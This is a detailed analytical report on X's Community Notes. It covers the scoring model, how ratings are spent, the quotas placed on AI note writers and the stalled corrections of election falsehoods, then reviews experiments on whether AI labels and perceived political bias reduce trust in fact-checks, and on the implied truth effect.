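Suppose two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 "helpful" and 4 "not helpful". Ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning people rate the first note, and eight from each side rate it helpful. Sixteen right-leaning people rate the second note, all as helpful, and four left-leaning people rate it, all as not helpful. This example assumes that every rater has an intercept of zero and a factor of −1 or +1, and that the overall mean is 0.17, the value Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) got from running X's model on its public data in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

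The first note has no political lean, so its average leftover approval is 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63. Its score is 0.63 × 20/28.97, or 0.43, and X displays it. For the second note, the model explains much of the approval by viewpoint. It gets a score of 0.22 and a factor of 0.52, so it fails both conditions, although exactly the same number of people liked it. The gap remains if more ratings arrive in the same proportions:

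| Ratings (80% "helpful") | Score of the bridged note | Score of the partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The bridged note needs 16 ratings to reach 0.40. The partisan note never reaches it, because its score approaches a limit of 0.33. Even a bridged note that everyone likes needs nine ratings under these assumptions, close to the minimum of about ten that X's team observes.

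A "helpful" rating can hurt a note. The model predicts each rating from the rater's generosity and viewpoint, and a note stays on display only if its ratings exceed those predictions by more than 0.40 on average. If the model predicts 0.67 for a generous rater on the note's side, a "helpful" rating, which counts as 1, exceeds the prediction by only 0.33 and lowers the average. Laprevotte shows that such a rating can push a note that is just above the threshold back below it.

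The formula doesn't account for every decision. X also sets minimum numbers of ratings, and since late 2025 it has run a second model that can display notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the main model, only 59.2% of the notes X had displayed met both of that model's conditions, although the reconstruction was imperfect.

### Where the ratings go

In Purnell's seven months of data, volunteers gave 33.6 million ratings to 423,915 notes, or about 165,000 ratings a day. Notes received an average of 79 ratings, nearly eight times the minimum of ten needed for display. If raters had spread their effort evenly, they could have given ten ratings to each of about 16,500 notes a day, but people and AI were proposing only about 2,100.

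But raters choose what to rate, and they mostly rate notes on posts they have come across. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. Volunteers can propose notes on posts that few people see, and can skip notes they don't find helpful.

Waiting rarely settles undecided notes, because many stop receiving ratings within days. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met all the main model's conditions except the required score of 0.40. About a third of them, 178,783, would reach that score if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of those at least six months old, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

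Raters may also avoid notes that take effort to judge. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied about 2,250 posts about vaccines that had attracted notes over eighteen months. They asked 382 survey participants how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Claims that participants thought were harder to check were significantly less likely to get a displayed note. The researchers favour the explanation that checking a plausible claim takes work, and a volunteer can move on to an easier note.

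The study can't show directly why raters stayed away. Weaker notes on difficult claims might also explain it, although the team used an AI fact-checking process to help rule out such explanations. If the effort of checking is the reason, AI writers will help least with the most plausible falsehoods, because they make notes easier to write but not much easier to check.

### What a displayed note costs in ratings

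For AI and human notes separately, Purnell divides the number of ratings on all notes by the number of notes that X displayed. This comes to 304 ratings per displayed AI note and 908 per displayed human note. If each rating takes 1.5 minutes, as Purnell assumes, volunteers spend nearly 8 hours per displayed AI note and nearly 23 per displayed human note.

The gap arises because X displayed AI notes about twice as often and each AI note received fewer ratings, 55 on average compared with 81. The lower number of ratings doesn't necessarily mean that AI notes need less work from raters. Li and Bakker found that their bot's notes got fewer ratings than human ones largely because they came later, and a late note that few people see will get few ratings. If AI notes drew as many ratings as human notes, they would take about 450 ratings per displayed note, half the human figure instead of a third.

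Ratings also keep arriving after X displays a note, so the averages include many ratings that weren't needed to get the note displayed. Volunteers were still unhappy about some of the work. They marked AI notes as "not needed" 277,282 times, which Purnell estimates took about 6,900 hours.

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 52% of displayed notes but received only 22% of all ratings, which is about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as all other writers combined. Those other writers include many volunteers with poor records, but Miller and colleagues also compare it with "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records. Of the ratings on Community Writer notes, 29% went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for top writers' notes.

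These averages don't predict what the next thousand notes will cost, because they describe notes that writers thought had a good chance. X offers AI writers four overlapping feeds of posts, from a small one where demand for a note is strongest to a very large one where it is weakest. Miller and colleagues' figures for June show how much harder the Community Writer has to search in the larger feeds:

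| Feed | Posts a day | Posts that pass its first filter | Drafts it submits | Submissions that X displays | Posts in the feed per displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 100% | 28.4% | 10.5% | 58 |
| Large | 2,308 | 86.4% | 29.8% | 7.9% | 65 |
| XL | 6,489 | 54.4% | 20.2% | 9.6% | 134 |
| XXL | 24,389 | 17.1% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 722 |

The display rate stays between 8% and 11% because the Community Writer becomes more selective as the feed gets larger. The extra searching takes computing power, which X can buy, and doesn't use up ratings. This can continue only while the feeds still contain posts that raters will agree about. After that, a writer can increase its output only by submitting weaker notes.

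The Community Writer sometimes makes a second try at a post after 45 minutes, to see whether a note is now worthwhile. It also proposes revised notes on posts where its first one hasn't been displayed. X displayed only 5.2% of the second tries and 5.7% of the revisions, about half the usual rate. If these notes draw as many ratings as others, raters do about twice as much work for each one displayed.

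Extra notes can also take ratings away from other notes. At Purnell's average of 55 ratings each, a thousand more AI notes would use 55,000 ratings, a third of what volunteers gave in a day. If volunteers don't rate more, some of those ratings will come from notes written by people, and the average per AI note doesn't include that loss.

### How X limits AI writers

X's entry tests for bots are not very selective. A bot's notes must have working links, contain no abuse, and be likely to appeal to people. To test their appeal, X uses a model to predict how helpful people would find the bot's 50 latest practice notes, then compares the scores with those of notes it has already displayed. At least 30% must score above the 20th percentile of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 13 never wrote 50 practice notes and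 5 failed this test. Of the 47 that passed, 32 published notes.

The daily quota is the stronger control. It depends on a writer's hit rate, which is the number of displayed notes minus rejected notes, divided by all counted notes. X calculates this rate over the past 14 days and over the latest 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so choosing posts that few people see doesn't lower a writer's rate.

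| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The first row shows roughly how an AI writer would do if it matched the average human writer. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, X displays 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%, for a hit rate (displayed minus rejected) of 1.4%.

Suppose an AI writer published 310 notes in the past 14 days. The hit rate excludes 60 of them, which are undecided with fewer than ten ratings. Of the other 250, X displayed 45, raters rejected 10 and 195 are undecided, so the hit rate is (45 − 10)/250, or 14%. For hit rates between 10% and 15%, the daily quota is 50 notes plus 30 for each percentage point above 10%, so the writer qualifies for 170 a day. But X also caps the quota at five times the writer's average daily output over the past month. If that average is 22, the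 writer can publish 110 notes tomorrow, and must raise its average before it can use the full 170.

If a writer reaches that volume by writing weaker notes, its quota falls quickly. With 32 notes displayed and 12 rejected out of 250, the hit rate would be 8% and the quota 36 a day. A sudden run of bad notes cuts the quota even faster. It drops to 5 a day if raters reject three of the writer's last five notes that received a verdict, and to 2 if they reject eight of the last ten.

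The quota of 500 notes a day applies to each account, so an operator with several accounts can exceed it. X's own Community Writer proposes notes on about 1,400 posts a day, which would take at least three accounts.

A writer's record also determines which posts it sees. Every writer starts with the small feed, which contains posts that several users have explicitly asked for a note on. To see more, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% and a rejection rate of no more than 10%. The largest feed is open only to writers with at least 100 more displayed notes than rejected ones over the past 90 days. A single indirect sign, such as a question to Grok, can be enough for a post to appear in that feed.

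The Community Writer adds its own filters. It selects promising posts, and two models each draft up to three notes per post. X's helpfulness predictor picks the best draft from each model, and another model estimates whether raters will approve each one. The passing threshold is lower when many users have requested a note. Drafts that also pass checks against past notes and source screenshots go to the raters.

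The Community Writer then uses a statistical model to choose which notes to delete early, based on how many good and bad ratings each note has from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters. Deleting a note after three or four ratings requires very high confidence, and from five ratings on, the normal threshold applies. Deleted notes still count as attempts in the hit rate.

Deleting notes early frees raters for other notes, but it gives the first few raters a lot of power. X's scoring rule requires about five ratings to reject a note, and a deletion can come before that. If the first three raters all come from the side that dislikes a correction, raters on the other side may never see it.

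The quota may also discourage writers from taking on contested subjects. A note lowers the 14-day hit rate if it gets dozens of ratings and no agreement, but not if few people see it. Suppose an AI writer covers only elections, and X displays 10 of its 250 counted notes while raters reject 5. Its hit rate is 2%, which limits it to 6 notes a day, even if every note is accurate.

### Corrections that stall

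Purnell separates the undecided AI notes into those that few people have rated and those that a polarisation filter blocks because their support comes mostly from one side. Of the 22,499 notes, 7,040 fell into the first group, which leaves about 15,500, or 69%, in the second. Purnell says that more ratings couldn't rescue the second group, but elsewhere explains that these notes stay undecided so that raters with different views can still approve them. More ratings could therefore help, but only if they come from the other side.

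X displays AI notes on divisive subjects more often than human ones. It displayed 13.2% of AI notes about war and conflict, compared with 7.1% of human ones. Most notes of both kinds still went undisplayed.

A correction can fail even when the facts are well established. In DiResta's example, a rumour about the Los Angeles ballot count began when a right-wing influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating results. The AP, the governor of California and law enforcement officials all disputed the rumour, and fact-checkers quickly published explanations, but X displayed none of the notes that people and AI writers proposed.

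In October 2026 DiResta's own bot submitted a note on another viral falsehood, that the candidate James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Building the bot has taught her that raters may not approve a correction even when it is accurate and neutrally worded.

The broadest evidence on elections comes from NewsGuard, which looked for posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterms. It found that 93.1% of them had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 had one, which implies a sample of about 190 posts. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk had posted at least four of the falsehoods, and none of those four posts had a note.

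NewsGuard's figure of 6.9% is close to the normal rate. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false had a displayed note. NewsGuard's result is still discouraging, because the posts in its sample drew millions of interactions in total, and notes on popular posts should get ratings more easily.

It also doesn't show that raters were the obstacle, since some of the posts may never have had a note proposed. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 English-language posts on which at least five users had requested a note, and found that political posts were less likely than others to get even a proposed one. This was before AI writers joined, and although they can propose notes for such posts, they can't make raters agree.

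### What the proposed remedies cost in human authority

Getting more people to rate is the remedy that leaves human authority intact. Purnell suggests badges for accuracy, performance reports and perhaps free subscriptions for the most reliable raters. About 1.4 million people have enrolled in the programme, so there are many people to ask. But some might rate to earn the reward, giving whatever rating seemed likely to count as accurate.

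Purnell also proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. X already gives top writers priority when it notifies raters. Raters would still make every decision, but the platform would have more influence over which notes get a decision. The largest AI writers have the best records, so they would receive even more of the raters' attention. Newcomers would then find it harder to get a first note displayed, which helps keep volunteers writing.

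Li and colleagues instead suggest grouping nearly identical notes and showing raters a few that really differ. This would require fewer ratings without favouring writers for their past success. A platform could also send a note to raters on the side that hasn't rated it yet. That would address one-sided support more directly than sending raters to successful writers' notes, though those raters might still decline or disagree.

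Another remedy is Laprevotte's rule for faster display, which judges a new note's ratings on eight measures: support, opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters, each measured separately on the left and the right. To qualify, the note must do at least as well on all eight as five notes X has already displayed, and no rejected note may do as well as the new note on all eight. The new note must also still qualify if one more strongly negative rating arrives.

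Using past ratings, Laprevotte estimates that the rule would add 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed over nearly ten months, an increase of 39%. People to whom X had shown notes at random rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X displayed. About a third of the added notes would no longer qualify once all their ratings were in. Waiting for those ratings would raise the helpful share to 91.0% but lose most of the speed.

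People would still supply every rating under this rule, but a smaller number of them could decide the outcome. X's main model had firmly rejected more than a third of the added notes, so in those cases the rule would override the existing standard of agreement. Manipulation by a single account would become harder, since one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but small groups would find it easier to get notes displayed.

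Li and colleagues also propose reusing approved notes when the same claim appears in a new post. One set of ratings could correct many posts, which would help with election rumours that return every few years. But nobody would have judged whether the note fits the new post, and a small difference in the claim or the picture could make an accurate note wrong. To address this, they suggest letting raters vote on the match separately.

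AI could also help people judge notes. For example, one AI system could criticize a note and check whether its sources support it while another defends it, leaving the rater to decide between them. Difficult claims would then take less work to judge, which matters if Wack and colleagues are right about effort. But if left-leaning and right-leaning raters rely on the same mistaken AI summary, they may agree on a false note, and bridging can't catch that error.

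Purnell goes further and suggests AI raters trained on past human ratings to represent several political viewpoints. Their ratings would be clearly labeled and count for less than human ones. They would speed up decisions on notes that people have ignored, but using them would abandon the principle behind Li and colleagues' case for AI writers, that only people decide what the public sees. A model can estimate how a conservative rater would probably react to a note, but that doesn't mean any conservative has approved it.

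Even AI ratings with a low weight could determine whether X displays a note. The bridged note in the earlier example needed 16 ratings to be displayed. Suppose ten people had rated it, and then twelve AI raters, each counting half as much as a person, rated it in the same proportions. X would display the note, and AI would have supplied more than a third of the weighted ratings.

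## Do people trust a fact-check less when they know AI wrote it?

Telling people that AI wrote a text sometimes makes them rate it as a little less accurate, but the text seems to change their minds about as much as it would if they weren't told. Corrections become less persuasive when people think the AI favours the other political party. This is a bigger problem for chatbot verdicts than for notes, because anyone who reads a Grok reply can see which model wrote it, while most readers of a displayed note never see its AI label.

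An AI label on a fact-check can affect what people believe about the claim, what they think of whoever checked it, or both. Someone may have a low opinion of AI and still give up a false belief because a note links to a convincing document. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, cite earlier findings that professional fact-checks influence even people who distrust fact-checkers.

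### Experiments on fact-checks

In a survey experiment that was part of Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study of Grok and Perplexity on X, chatbot fact-checks made the beliefs of 1,592 American participants more accurate. The improvement was about as large as professional fact-checks had produced in other researchers' experiments, though the comparison is approximate because those experiments used different claims and participants. An early test, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found no significant gain in discernment from ChatGPT's fact-checks, although human-written ones did help. ChatGPT misjudged some of the headlines and was unsure about others, so the result may have had nothing to do with people's attitudes to AI.

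When Renault and his co-authors named the model, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Republicans probably responded more strongly to Grok, since people who ask it for fact-checks on X are much more likely to be Republicans. But people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats, and naming it caused no split, so a partisan audience is not enough to make a chatbot's name divisive. The difference may be that Grok has a famous owner with well-known politics.

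He and colleagues tested chatbots that had political leanings but no famous name. They built two on GPT 5.1, one limited to left-leaning news sites and the other to right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a bot about each headline, and rated their trust again. In the first experiment everyone used both bots, and in the second people chose one. The researchers didn't state the bots' politics, but they listed typical sources for each, such as The Guardian or Breitbart, and most people recognised the leaning.

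When the bot's verdict was right, trust in true headlines rose by about 1 point and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8. Wrong verdicts also shifted people's trust. The bot's effect on false headlines did not depend on how far participants thought its politics were from their own. This perceived distance mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side, and only in the first experiment, where people who saw the bot as politically distant gained slightly less trust in those headlines than people who saw it as closer to the middle.

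In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People outside a survey can also choose their checker, so they may seldom consult one they think is biased against them. They can still see its answers when someone else asks, as happens in public threads on X.

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann compared AI directly with other checkers. In September 2025, 1,450 Republicans scrolled through a simulated Facebook-style feed of 17 posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them false. Each post carried no label or a fact-check attributed at random to fact-checkers, other users or AI. The experiment measured how often people liked, shared or commented on the posts, not whether they believed them.

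| Label on a false post | Engagement | Change from no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | |
| Fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

Hegemann (2025) found in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* that AI labels reduced engagement by 1.3 points more than fact-checkers' labels did. This advantage held up when Hegemann reweighted the sample to match Republicans nationally. The difference between labels from AI and from other users was too small to detect. Labels of any kind also widened the gap in engagement between true and false posts from 1.5 points to 4.4, so they didn't simply discourage engagement with all posts. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than other checkers. A 2020 experiment had found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false posts, so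 attitudes may have changed as people became used to AI. Hegemann's findings may not apply to Democrats, who have less reason to prefer AI to professional fact-checkers.

The sources an AI cites can also matter. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026), 682 Americans saw a partisan false story and then an AI verdict that cited sources from their own side, the other side or a third party. The choice of sources made a difference only in some combinations. Corrections worked better when the AI cited a source from the participant's own side to debunk a story that favoured that side. Every reader sees the same note, but its writer can choose sources that the likely believers of a rumour trust, for example by citing Fox News against a false story that flatters Republicans.

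*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why people trust automated fact-checkers. In the experiment, 291 American adults saw a verdict from either a human or an AI, with an explanation based on evidence, an explanation based on features typical of fake news, or no explanation. Trust depended on whether the interface made people think of machines as objective and precise or as lacking human judgment. People understood evidence-based checking better than feature-based checking, but it was more likely to make them think of machines as lacking judgment. Community Notes rely on evidence, so an AI label on them might raise the same doubt. Each of the six groups had about 49 people, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between human and AI checkers.

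### Labels on other kinds of text

Larger experiments have tested AI labels on policy arguments, news articles and science posts. They provide only indirect evidence about fact-checks, because most of these texts don't contradict something the reader has just seen.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change that gain, how accurate participants judged the argument to be, or how willing they were to share it.

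The estimated difference between an AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. A label could therefore have reduced the arguments' effect by up to about a fifth without the experiment detecting it, but a larger reduction is unlikely. Older participants responded less to the argument when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human expert had. The team chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so people may react differently when a label accompanies a correction of something they care about.

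Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find a penalty for labeling content as AI-written. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article about universal basic income. Half of the versions ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of its range. It also lowered interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or general concern about misinformation online.

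The most worrying result comes from *Visible sources and invisible risks*, in which Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight AI-written health posts, half true and half false, in the style of the social network Weibo. A red line at the top of some posts warned that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. If the same happened with Community Notes, a label would make readers trust correct notes less and wrong notes more.

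Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. A simpler explanation is that the label made people less sure of their judgment. The researchers selected true posts that test readers rated above 3.5 and false posts that they rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label moved uncertain readers towards the middle of the scale, it would lower ratings of the true posts and raise ratings of the false ones. Because the experiment covered only two health topics and used an alarming label, it is weak evidence about how readers would react to a small "AI-written" mark under a note.

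### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Wang and colleagues found that a label changed ratings of a text without changing opinions about its subject, so whether a study finds that labels damage trust can depend on which of the two it measured. The difference in measures doesn't explain everything, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no penalty.

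The effect of an AI label also depends on its wording and on what readers compare it with. An "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than content a platform has "detected" as AI-generated. For many Republicans, the alternative to AI is a fact-checker they consider partisan. Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. An AI label can help simply because these readers trust the alternative less.

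The surrounding content may also matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites a series of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also cites evidence that this loss of trust occurs mainly where people think some of the content is by AI and some isn't. This is the case on Community Notes, where people and AI write notes in the same format. On a chatbot's account, where every answer comes from AI, readers learn nothing new from a label.

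Familiarity with generative AI seems to reduce the trust penalty. When Wang's team ran its survey in mid-2024, about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology. Participants who first read a short explanation of it lowered their ratings of the labelled article less. If that holds generally, the penalties measured in 2024 are probably larger than they would be today. Those penalties were already small enough to miss easily, which may be why some experiments found one and others did not.

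### When people think the AI has taken sides

A political reputation does more damage than an AI label. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the view most economists hold without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read a message about bias:

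- One group read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, without mention of a political side.
- A second group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- A third group read the same warning, plus facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to dislike.

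Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no message, by 0.93 among those who read the partisan warning, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The stronger message cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who dropped the misconception entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, so a company can probably admit that its model makes mistakes without losing much influence.

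The transcripts suggest that people who had read the strongest warning stayed engaged. They wrote and argued more, as people tend to do when they feel an opponent is challenging them. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally, although among people who had read no warning, Republicans were more likely to suspect ChatGPT of bias.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found a much larger effect of perceived politics than He and colleagues did. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings stated the bias outright, while He's participants had to infer it from a list of news sites. The topics also differed. People may care little whether a particular headline is true, but beliefs about immigration or taxes are often part of their politics. He's bots also cited fact-checking sites where they could, whereas ChatGPT in the other study was openly trying to change people's minds. For a short correction with a link, the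 effect would probably fall between the two, and be larger on subjects where people already have strong views.

The experiment offers less support for the idea that a company's owner is the problem. Adding information about Altman's politics increased the loss only from 23% to 28%, and the two estimates are too close to tell apart. But Elon Musk is far better known as a political figure than Altman was to most participants, and many X users already have an opinion of him. Renault and his co-authors found a partisan split over Grok from its name alone.

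If half of a chatbot's readers think it favours the other party, and it persuades those readers 28% less, its average effect falls by only 14%, but the entire loss is among one party's readers. A chatbot that looks nearly as effective as a neutral one in a national survey may therefore widen the gap between the parties' beliefs.

An AI's partisan reputation can also help. Renault and his co-authors found that both Democrats and Republicans mostly ask chatbots about posts by Republicans. If Republicans see Grok as on their side, they may accept its corrections of those posts more readily than a newspaper's, much as Zhu's participants did when the AI cited sources from their side. The same reputation would make Grok less useful for convincing Democrats that a Republican's post is true.

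People are right to trust a model less if it slants its answers. But DiGiuseppe and Robison used the same model with the same instructions in every group, so the 28% loss came from reputation alone. Their stronger message also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally, by 0.10 standard deviations. Attacks on one company's model may therefore somewhat lower trust in other companies' models, including those that write accurate notes.

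### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets rules on disclosing the use of AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. National authorities can now enforce it, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems that summer but left most of Article 50 on schedule. The article's fourth paragraph requires organisations to disclose when AI generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A separate rule requires the makers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that rule, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

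The duty to disclose AI-written text doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI draft before publication can therefore leave off the label. DiResta's election bot would seem to qualify too, because DiResta approves each draft.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to other AI-written notes on X. The volunteers' ratings might count as human review. But a developer's bot writes the note, raters decide whether it appears, and X publishes it, so it isn't obvious who has editorial responsibility. Grok's replies could not qualify because no human reviews them before they are posted, although their readers already know that a chatbot wrote them.

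The exemption could make the label more useful. If publishers follow the rule, a label on a news text means that no responsible person has checked it, which is a better reason for caution than AI authorship alone. But readers would need to know the rule, and they couldn't assume that unlabeled text was written by a human. The experiments didn't test this directly, because their labels showed only who wrote the text, not whether anyone had reviewed it.

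### Minutes in a survey, months on a platform

These experiments all measured reactions during or just after a single session. Gallegos's participants read one message, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's exchanged three rounds with ChatGPT. Hegemann's took a median of 11 minutes to go through the feed and answer the questions. Regular users of X may see hundreds of AI-written notes and replies in a year, and their opinion of the AI writers will depend partly on how accurate those notes and replies prove to be.

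Repeated use could raise or lower trust. People may grow used to AI-written corrections and stop noticing the label, as the results on familiarity suggest. But Lin and Zhang, and separately Wang's team, cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The effects of political attacks could also accumulate. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, one short message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, but they didn't test whether the loss lasts or grows when people hear the same accusation for months.

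Survey participants have to look at the correction, while someone on X who dislikes Grok can scroll past its replies, so the experiments probably overstate how much AI fact-checks influence people who already distrust them. The experiments also can't show how people who had trusted Grok felt about its next answer after it misdated the Boston rally.

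## Do more corrections make people doubt true information?

More corrections can make people doubt true information, but the measured effects are small and run in opposite directions. Labels on some false posts can make the unlabelled ones look more believable, while general warnings about misinformation can make people believe less of everything, including true reports. Both problems are harder to fix when a system labels only falsehoods, as Community Notes does. Chatbots also confirm true posts about as often as they reject false ones, but few people see those answers.

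### When a missing label looks like approval

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when fact-checkers label only some of the false headlines people see. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them invented. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced.

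People rated 18.7% of the tagged false headlines as accurate, compared with 22.0% when no headlines had tags. But when only some false headlines were tagged, people rated 22.9% of the untagged ones as accurate, and belief in true headlines rose from 53.0% to 54.2%. These increases were about a third as large as the drop for tagged headlines. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

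In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The label was much more visible this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. One group saw only "FALSE" stamps, and another also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
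|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamps did more good than harm here, widening the gap between true and false headlines from about 11 points to 23 across stamped and unstamped headlines combined. But the stamps covered most of the false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that if fact-checkers label fewer than a third of false headlines, the spillover outweighs the warnings and people believe and share more falsehoods. On X, only about 7% of the posts that people question and Grok judges false have a displayed note.

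That doesn't mean Community Notes are making matters worse, because the spillover should shrink when readers know that labels are rare. Pennycook and colleagues describe the inference with Bayes' rule, which tells a reader how far to update a belief on new evidence. If checkers never label a true post by mistake, the rule simplifies to:

belief in an unlabelled post = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Here p is how likely the post seemed before, and c is the chance that a false post would have received a label. Suppose every post seems 40% likely to be true at first, and nobody believes a post once it has a label. The result then depends on how many false posts have labels and how many the reader thinks do:

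| Reader's guess at coverage | Actual coverage | Belief in an unlabelled post | Average belief in false posts, labelled or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 42% | 39% |
| 30% | 30% | 49% | 34% |
| 30% | 7% | 49% | 45% |
| 75% | 7% | 73% | 68% |

Readers who correctly guess how common notes are will always be better off with notes, and more so as coverage grows. But readers who think notes are common when they are rare can end up believing more falsehoods than if there were no notes. AI note writers could reduce this harm by putting notes on more false posts, or increase it if people come to assume that AI checks everything. The risk is probably greatest for popular posts, since readers might reasonably expect raters to have caught a viral falsehood. Most of the false midterm posts that NewsGuard checked had no note.

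The experiments also differ from a real feed. The researchers recruited participants through an online work platform and showed them stamps on a large share of the headlines. Someone on X may scroll past hundreds of posts before seeing a note, and may draw no conclusion from the posts without one.

### When warnings lower belief in everything

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found the opposite spillover. In autumn 2022 they ran the same experiment with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw either two ordinary control posts or two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated three true statements and two invented ones from 1 to 4.

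Fact-checks worked best on the false statements. In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised which politician had made a claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points, and one that focused on the claim itself lowered it by 0.37. The politician-focused version also lowered belief in true statements by 0.11 points, while the claim-focused version had no significant effect on them. In Poland, the claim-focused version lowered belief in true statements by 0.16 points, and the politician-focused version had no significant effect on them. These results don't clearly show which wording is safer. None of the messages had a significant effect in Hong Kong, perhaps because the sample there was younger.

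Only the fact-checks in the United States made people better at telling true statements from false ones. Compared with those fact-checks, the tips and the news coverage lowered belief in false statements by less, and several of them lowered belief in true statements by about as much. In Poland, one version of the news coverage made people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true information can do net harm, because people see far more true claims than false ones. Based on their American figures, the fact-check about the politician does net harm when fewer than roughly 23% of the claims people see are false. This assumes that losing belief in a true claim does as much harm as an equal loss of belief in a false claim does good. False claims probably make up well under 23% of most feeds.

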